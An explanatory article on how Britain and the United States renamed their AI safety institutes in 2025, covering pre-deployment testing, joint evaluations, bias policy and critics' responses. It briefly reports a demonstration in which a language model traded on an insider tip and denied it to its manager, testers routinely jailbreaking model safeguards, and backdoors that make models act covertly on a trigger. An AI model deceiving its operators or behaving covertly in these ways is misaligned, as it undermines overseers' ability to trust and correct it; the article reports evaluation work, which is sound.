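# The renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes in 2025

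## What were the two institutes before 2025?

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) were government bodies that tested the most capable AI models, sometimes before the developers released them to the public. Both date from the first days of November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the same initials. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and renamed it again in autumn 2026. Much of the institutes' work under the old names already dealt with weapons, hacking and AI systems that act on their own, so dropping the word "safety" may have changed their purpose less than it seems.

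### Founding and powers

Britain's institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce was a research team inside government that studied frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the permanent institute on 26 October. It opened on 2 November, the second day of the summit. Its partners at launch included the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government divided up that department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according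 to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The American institute followed from an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in the week of the summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that had worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) promised from the start that the institute would work with its British counterpart. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

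Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, said that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its research would depend on access to frontier systems, which the leading companies had only pledged to give. Remarks that NIST (2023) published two weeks after the summit described an American approach that combined "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluation. Biden's order did contain some reporting requirements, as the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* noted, but these fell far short of requiring companies to let officials test their models.

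So the institutes got access to models by agreement with the developers. On 29 August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after their release. UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's June 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before deployment, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. By November 2024, the British government also planned to put its institute on a statutory footing.

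### How pre-deployment evaluation works

In a pre-deployment evaluation, outside testers measure a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards while the developer can still change it. UK AISI could not test every model. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it selected models by estimating the risk of harmful capabilities, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and by considering how accessible each model would be.

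The company then grants access, and the kind of access matters because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and an attacker who gets round the refusal will get the answer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) therefore argued that evaluators need a "helpful only" version, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They also need to be able to switch safeguards off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. Developers were not obliged to provide any of this.

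Time also limited testing. UK AISI wrote up its methods, points of comparison and report outline before a model arrived, so that staff could start at once. It was also piloting three tiers of testing, beginning with automated tests that took a few days. If these showed a worrying jump in ability, staff spent one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards. A serious finding at that stage could lead to several weeks of work by outside experts. The institute called this scheme an ideal it had not yet reached.

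The testers work through one risk domain at a time, such as biology or hacking, and they have several techniques:

- Question sets, which another AI model usually grades, give a quick reading of what the model knows.
- In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and a goal, for instance to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system.
- Red-teaming means that experts spend time trying to break the safeguards or to extract dangerous help.
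- In uplift studies, people attempt a task with and without the AI, which shows whether it helps them more than a web search would.

In their first joint test of an unreleased model, staff at US AISI and UK AISI began by running the tests on a small development set of tasks and checking the results for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They fixed those faults, ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote their findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

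The findings go to the developer before release, so that it can block attacks that worked or strengthen safeguards in areas where the model complied with harmful requests. The public sees only some of the findings because others are commercially or militarily sensitive. UK AISI gave each company and each test a code name.

The developer still decides whether to release the model. UK AISI stressed this repeatedly, and in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published after it had evaluated 16 models, it wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'" This caution was justified, because a few weeks of testing reveals only what the testers manage to get out of the model in that time. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that real users would probably discover further ways to raise the model's performance and get past its safeguards. A high score on a dangerous task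 is therefore more informative than a low one.

### What "safety" and "security" can mean

Most of this testing concerns two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for attacks, weapons or crime. Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot stop or correct it. At Bletchley, UK AISI showed a small demonstration of loss of control by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A language model played a stock trader at a fictional company in trouble and received an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and when its manager asked, it often denied having inside information. This was a toy environment, and UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions from it about real deployments.

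Are these matters of safety or of security? In everyday English, safety suggests protection from accidents and side effects, and security suggests protection from hostile people and states. Politicians in 2023 often used "safety" for something wider still. In London during the summit, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed deepfakes, violations of data privacy and algorithmic discrimination among the predictable threats that her administration had set out to address. (Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of a group by an automated system.)

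The British founding paper included both AI safety and AI security in the institute's scope, but its formal definitions differed from everyday usage. DSIT defined "AI safety" as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of any harm from AI, "deliberate or accidental", whether physical, psychological, social or economic. That would include a chatbot helping a terrorist with a chemical weapon. "AI security" was much narrower and meant protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them, such as a spy stealing a chatbot's code.

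This makes the later change of name harder to interpret. An institute could move from "safety" to "security" in the everyday sense and still test for chemical weapons exactly as before, since that work was always about hostile people. Work on bias does not fit the new word. Loss of control is harder to classify, because the danger need not involve a hostile person, but the possible harm is on the scale of threats that security officials deal with.

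### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said they would "work seamlessly with each other". *US, UK Pledge AI Safety Collaboration in a Newly-Signed Memorandum of Understanding*, on the technology site Hackster, quoted a statement in which Raimondo spoke of "the full spectrum of risks", to national security and to broader society.

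In October and November 2024, the two institutes and Singapore's institute tested a public model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used standard benchmarks on harmless subjects, including one that measured performance across fourteen languages. NIST said the exercise was meant to teach the institutes how to run tests together, not to produce new results.

The tests of unreleased models were more serious. The institutes first tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and published their findings on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They then tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December, and published those findings on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with a few existing ones. Developers have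 long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, "apprentice"-level hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI, improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
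| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes found o1 largely on a par with the older models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. But the table also shows that the measurements in these reports were rough, so a ten-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable. The December report compared o1 with the same four models that appeared in the November comparison, including the upgraded Sonnet. Those models had presumably not changed much in a month, so the top score among them should have stayed about the same. Instead, it rose from 36% to 46% on the British hacking challenges and from 47% to 58% on general reasoning, and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks. The testers had adapted their software for o1, which had trouble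 using tools, and this may partly explain the differences.

In biology, US AISI gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 also improved with such tools. UK AISI ran biological tests too but did not publish the results. Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. US AISI got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available methods, and UK AISI found that it could do so routinely. The published evaluation of o1 had no section on safeguards.

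Neither report covered bias, discrimination or privacy.

### What was on the early agendas

In November 2023, DSIT named societal impacts as one of four areas for the British institute's early evaluations. This area covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy, and systemic discrimination. The other three were capabilities that help malicious actors, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. UK AISI also did some work on bias. In one experiment, it asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figure was 13%, and the model usually recommended becoming a historian.

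That experiment dates from the institute's first months, and bias rarely appears in its later work. In April 2024 the institute tested public models on cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Societal impacts remained a priority in October 2024, but UK AISI did not mention bias in its description of the subject. It now described the subject as whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI's advice is safe, and added that the team had begun to consider criminal misuse and "social destabilisation". Of the 18 research posts that UK AISI listed in February 2025, one was mainly about social effects, a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. Most of the rest dealt with evaluation methods, dangerous capabilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting.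 The British institute had therefore moved most of the way towards an agenda of security, in the everyday sense of the word, while it still had "safety" in its name.

The American founding documents put more emphasis on social harm. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), US AISI would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, harmful algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Its two joint evaluations of unreleased models covered none of those four subjects. Security agencies were already helping the institute with its testing about six months before "safety" was dropped from its name. For the o1 evaluation, it drew on experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the hacking tests, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department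 of Homeland Security for the biology tests.

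## What did Britain announce in February 2025?

Britain dropped the word "safety" before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios (2025) had reported the change a day earlier, quoting Kyle as saying that Britain was "doubling down" its focus on the most serious risks.

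Kyle and his department, DSIT, explained the change in four texts. On the day of the announcement, DSIT issued the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also published Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. The letter became public on 12 March (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

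Much of the early news coverage quoted the press release, which differs from the other three texts on some important points.

| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Written statement, 24 February | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work with Ministry of Defence scientists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
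| Bias and freedom of speech | "will not focus on" | "not looking into" free speech, "not deciding" what counts as bias | "doesn't centre on" | "will not focus on" |
| Where work on bias happens instead | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Danger from the models themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models "open or closed" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Danger from the models themselves

Someone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the British government was no longer worried about loss of control. DSIT's examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human wrongdoer. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". The article first appeared at 12:01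 a.m. London time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had the same worry. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that the new focus covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator" and left out systems that malfunction, for example in an electricity grid or on a battlefield. It compared worrying only about misuse to asking who is flying an airplane without asking whether the airplane is safe.

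In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He was milder in Parliament. His written statement and letter do not mention artificial general intelligence. Both cite the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the "possibility" that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people.

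So Kyle counted loss of control as a security issue, and the government continued to do so. When Lloyd described the institute's research to the House of Lords on the government's behalf in October 2025, she included "risks from autonomous systems" (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

DSIT's reason for leaving the subject out of the press release is unclear. A press office might prefer to lead with child abuse and fraud, which need no explanation. But one sentence would have been enough to mention the subject, and the omission misled some early readers about what the institute would do.

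### What the government added

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government said the team would research a range of crime and security issues and named one, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Ministers had announced earlier that month that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for that purpose, and the team was to look for further ways to stop abusers. Kyle said in Munich that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which criminals used live deepfakes on a video call to impersonate bank officials and stole $25 million.

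None of the four texts gave the new team's size or budget. Some of the coverage also overstated its role. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* credited the team with tackling chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, but DSIT had described these as subjects for the whole institute, which had been testing for them since its first months. Fraud and child abuse images were newer subjects. Neither was among the early evaluation areas that DSIT listed in 2023, although "cyber-criminality" was. By October 2024 the institute's societal impacts researchers had begun to consider criminal misuse, and the announcement gave that work its own team and a partner ministry.

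It is harder to say how much was new about the defence and intelligence partners. DSIT named three:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those that serve both legitimate research and weapons.
- The National Cyber Security Centre is the government's technical authority on cyber security.
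- The Laboratory for AI Security Research was the third.

In the speech, Kyle said that the institute "will collaborate" with the defence laboratory. Ten days later, he told Onwurah that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with the laboratory. Either the collaboration began within those ten days or, more likely, the government had presented existing contacts as a new partnership.

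The institute's links with the security agencies went back further. DSIT's founding paper for the institute said it would draw on experts from "the defence and national security community". By May 2024 its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, according to UK AISI.

Kyle also said in Munich, and repeated to Parliament, that he had told the institute to be at the forefront of examining models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Openly released systems had been within the institute's scope since 2023, and it had helped to test Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the new part was "wherever they come from". Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and then said that Britain had to examine models from every jurisdiction. He did not name China, but earlier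 in the speech he had given DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose latest model had startled the industry a few weeks before, as an example of sudden innovation.

The instruction gave the institute no new power over developers. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing a closed one in any depth still requires the company's cooperation. Kyle assured his audience that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". He also said that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether the institute had done as he asked. None of the four texts mentioned the government's plan, announced only months earlier, to put the institute on a statutory footing.

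### Bias and freedom of speech

According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The only reason given was the need to concentrate on the most serious risks. Kyle gave another reason in Munich, saying that the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians", and that it was not their place to decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

This is partly true. Even DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report on the department's own work against bias, acknowledged that nobody can tell whether an AI system treats people unfairly without first defining a fair outcome, and people disagree about that for political reasons. But a scientist can measure a difference in treatment without deciding whether it is fair. The institute's experiment on career advice for teenagers had produced figures that ministers, companies and voters could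 judge for themselves.

The mention of free speech is odder, because the institute had no programme on it to give up, and the founding paper did not list it as a subject of evaluation. The closest subjects it listed were disinformation, manipulation and the effect of AI on democracy, and Kyle did not say whether the institute would keep studying them. The texts of the announcement rule out only bias and free speech, but Meyer took the announcement to mean that the institute was dropping societal risks altogether. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) assumed that the institute would drop disinformation as well as bias.

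UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* (2025) quotes a DSIT spokesperson as saying that bias and free speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong as a description of what the government had promised. In 2023, DSIT had listed bias under the heading "Evaluation priorities" and suggested that the institute might develop ways to analyse training data for it. At the launch, the UK government said that the institute would explore "all the risks", and the first examples it gave were bias and misinformation.

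The spokesperson's claim is more accurate as a description of the institute's daily work. Besides the career-advice experiment, UK AISI published only one piece of bias research in its early months, a repeat of a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. The staff gave the same prompts to a wider range of models, some newer, and took the first twelve images from each. The newer models produced better images, but the images still contained stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some of these models still produced people who were mostly not white.

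In the same paper, UK AISI wrote in February 2024 that its future work on society would concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", the effects of AI on people's minds and beliefs. That month, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair, that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the societal impacts work. Hogarth described that work as studying how using AI affects people and which tasks they use it for, and did not mention bias.

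The institute had therefore mostly moved away from the subject under a Conservative government, a year before Kyle ruled it out. But Meyer pointed out that it had invited grant applications on AI's potential to reinforce social biases when used in transport or the emergency services. Kyle was ending a commitment that the institute had largely stopped acting on, so the practical loss was small, but critics could no longer hold the institute to its founding paper.

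### Where the work on bias was supposed to go

Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply by the time he published. DSIT told UKTN that it "remains committed to tackling bias in AI" by supporting the market and regulators. Kyle gave a fuller answer on 24 February, in his written statement and in the letter. He wrote that his department was dealing with these matters elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance (methods of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

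This was a weak answer. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition that DSIT had launched in 2023, so it was not taking over anything from the institute. According to DSIT, it provided a little over £465,000, funded four projects and "concluded in March 2025", the month after Kyle named it as the place where his department was handling bias.

The projects were useful, but most dealt with specialised systems. The Open University studied software that predicts how its students will do. King's College London worked on a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients, and the Alan Turing Institute on one that analyses sentiment in financial news. Only the fourth, by the company Coefficient Systems, compared general-purpose language models of the kind the institute tests. Its researchers generated CVs that were almost identical except for the applicants' names and asked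 nine models to rank them. The models showed racial and gender bias, which varied with the job. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job.

In November 2025 an MP asked about requiring developers to disclose the biases they discover. Narayan (2025), a junior minister at DSIT, pointed to existing law and support for regulators in a reply titled *Artificial Intelligence*. He also mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, in the past tense. None of these measures replaces an evaluator that can examine a frontier model before release.

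### A renewed focus on unchanged work

Kyle's best-known sentence about the renaming seems to contradict itself. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the press release, "but this renewed focus" would protect citizens and allies. In the same release, the UK government announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". In the written statement of 24 February, Kyle instead said that they "will continue to be a driving principle". He added that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's team had "always focussed on".

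Ian Hogarth made the same case in the press release, before any critics had responded, saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". His earlier reports partly support him. In February 2024 he put misuse first among the institute's four areas of testing, and the misuse work was specifically about chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. But he put societal impacts second, and he called the institute's first major project a "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier systems. A few months earlier, DSIT had defined "sociotechnical" as covering social as well as technical questions, with bias as its first example.

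The record supports Hogarth's claim about the institute's focus if he meant that most of its effort went into security in the everyday sense, but not if he meant that it had never been responsible for anything else. The findings that Kyle used in Munich to justify the new name all came from work done under the old one. He said that in 2024 models had for the first time reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they examined. His use of these results suggests that he did not want the institute to do something quite different.

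"Won't change" therefore fairly describes the institute's main testing programme, but Kyle did change less central parts of its remit by creating a team and withdrawing a commitment.

### How critics responded

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of AI and data on society, made the fullest objection. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. In comments printed in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he objected that the government had promised to deal with a wider range of harms through the institute and now seemed to have no plan for them. The fate of the Fairness Innovation Challenge suggests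 that his concern was justified.

Kyle and Birtwistle both cited the International AI Safety Report, Kyle as a reason to take loss of control seriously and Birtwistle as evidence that AI systems amplify social and political biases and already cause discrimination. Kyle said in Munich that the new name matched "what most people would expect" of such an institute, while Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither cited polling in these statements. Birtwistle also told The Independent that biased AI had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and that the public could turn against the technology if governments ignored the problem. Such a backlash could slow the rapid adoption of AI that Kyle wanted.

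Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told UKTN that security and transparency support each other, and that a government which loses interest in the data used to train models leaves decisions about that data to the big internet platforms. Dudfield read a good deal into the announcement, since none of the four texts mentions transparency or training data. The institute had also never controlled what data companies train on. At most, it gave up the idea of developing tools to inspect that data for bias.

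The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was concerned instead about the partnership with the defence laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security agencies. She argued that these models have security holes of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate such risks, but feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would get these systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

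DSIT said that the partners would assess the risks of frontier AI. It had not proposed that the institute should approve anything for military use, and the institute had always refused to certify models as safe. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to dismiss, because the same press release announced a government agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

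People who thought Britain worried too much about AI risk also criticised the renaming. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, said Kyle should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Like Hogarth, she thought the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, and she said renaming it therefore "achieves little".

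## What did the United States change in June 2025, and again in 2026?

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute had dropped "safety" from its name less than four months earlier. By the time of Lutnick's announcement, the Trump administration had already repealed the executive order behind the US institute and rewritten the terms on which outside researchers worked with it. The institute was renamed again in autumn 2026 because Trump had told the government to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

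### January to March 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI as one of his first acts on returning to office. This did not abolish the institute, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but it left the institute without the policy it was meant to serve. In his own order later in January, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

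The institute and its parent agency, NIST, were also losing their leaders. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI institute's first director, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The cuts targeted people still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. Most of the AI institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Meyer wrote that the institute was "effectively done for".

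The institute survived. In its defense that week, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. In the remarks Meyer quoted, none of them defended its work on discrimination or privacy. They argued for the institute on grounds that the new administration might accept, and Lutnick later kept it on similar grounds.

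Lutnick hinted at his views at his confirmation hearing in late January, about two weeks before Peter Kyle announced the British change in Munich. He praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch model" like the one in cybersecurity, where the government sets standards and companies follow them voluntarily. He also said he wanted the world to adopt American standards, and the center's new name in June included the word "Standards."

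The clearest sign of a change in priorities before June came in early March, when NIST sent a revised research agreement to the members of the institute's consortium, more than 280 outside organisations that helped it develop guidelines and measurements. Wired first reported the revision. Smith (2025) wrote in Tech Policy Press that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

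Biometric Update, a trade publication, made the stronger claim that NIST instructed partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's narrower account is probably right, because it is more specific about what NIST deleted, and Biometric Update traced the instruction to the same agreement. The agreement applied to consortium members, not to the institute's own staff, who were testing unreleased models under separate arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

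The new wording also introduced "ideological bias", which suggests that a system favours one side in politics, not that it discriminates against a group of people. A month earlier, Kyle had said that it was not for the British institute's scientists to decide what counts as bias. NIST was now asking American scientists to work against a kind of bias that the president had named in an order.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

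Lutnick announced the new center, CAISI, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said, "For far too long, censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ..." He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

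The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School called this "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick seemed to be both freeing companies from security standards and holding them to such standards. The contradiction mostly disappears if "these standards" meant the censorship and regulations in Lutnick's previous sentence. But on that reading, it is hard to see how the complaint applied to US AISI, which had no power to regulate or censor anybody. Lutnick gave no example of censorship, and he was probably criticizing the Biden administration's approach to AI in general.

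The department then gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI.
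4. Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' systems.
5. Develop and carry out evaluations together with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

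Much of this was not new, since US AISI already had voluntary agreements with developers and help from the security agencies. CAISI would also stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). The work on adversaries' systems and foreign regulation was a bigger change, because the institute's known tests had all been of American models and its dealings with other governments had been about joint testing.

### "Demonstrable risks"

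CAISI was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its evaluations for national security. The department did not define "demonstrable", but it most naturally means that a test can show the risk exists now. For example, a tester can give a model a hacking challenge and see whether it succeeds, or ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and compare its answers with an expert's. No current test can show whether a future system will escape human control.

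That reading would explain why loss of control is missing from the list, but not why bias is missing too. Bias is easy to demonstrate, as the British experiment with CVs had just shown. Some warning signs of loss of control can also be demonstrated, at least in a toy environment like that of the insider-trading test shown at Bletchley. So the department's choice of examples, rather than the word "demonstrable", pointed CAISI towards weapons and hacking. Because the department wrote "such as", CAISI's staff could still study loss of control without going beyond their instructions.

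The three examples were not new, either. US AISI had published results on hacking and biology in 2024, before Trump took office. It had also measured how well a model can improve other machine-learning models, which the department left out. Evaluators care about that ability because AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise.

### Adversaries' models and foreign regulation

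Two of the tasks concern AI from abroad. The first is close to economic intelligence. CAISI was to assess how good foreign systems are, who is adopting them and who is ahead. A model could be safe and still matter a great deal to that assessment. The second is a security inspection for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a system behave differently in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might write sound code for most customers but insert a weakness when it recognises a certain company's software. The department also asked CAISI to look for "other covert, malicious behavior".

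It named no country, but by 2026 NIST was reporting on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

The search for covert behaviour could indirectly bring loss-of-control risks back into the center's work, because testing whether a foreign model hides something from its users requires much the same methods as testing whether any model deceives its operators. However, the department assigned this search only for adversaries' systems, so it would not cover an American model that learned during training to deceive people, with no foreign government involved.

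Opposing regulation abroad is the oddest of the six tasks for an office in a measurement agency. The department did not say which rules it thought burdensome, but the most likely target is the European Union's AI Act, which puts legal duties on companies that sell AI in Europe. CAISI's test results are useful to other governments only if they trust them, which is harder when the same office has to argue against their rules. But American diplomats and trade officials routinely oppose foreign regulation, and people who understand AI evaluation might make the argument better informed.

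"Dominance" of international standards is also stronger than Lutnick's language in January, when he talked about the world heeding American standards. International standards are usually negotiated, and if one country announces that it wants to dominate them, others may be less willing to agree.

### Security without the word

CAISI's remit is at least as much about security as the British institute's, although only the British institute has "security" in its name. The department used the word "security" in the tasks on guidelines, evaluations and adversaries' systems, and it listed defence and intelligence agencies as partners. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the old institute's name.

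"Innovation", by contrast, appears in the new name and in Lutnick's remarks but in none of the six tasks. The closest tasks are helping companies with voluntary standards and protecting them from foreign rules. The American tasks also cover security, although the two new names alone would suggest that Britain had chosen security and America had chosen growth.

The table compares what the two governments announced. The British column combines Kyle's speech and statement with his department's press release.

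| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Risks listed | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, backdoors, foreign influence |
| Bias or "censorship" | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | No mention of bias; complaint about past "censorship" |
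| Loss of control | Missing from the press release; "catastrophic" in Kyle's speech | Not mentioned |
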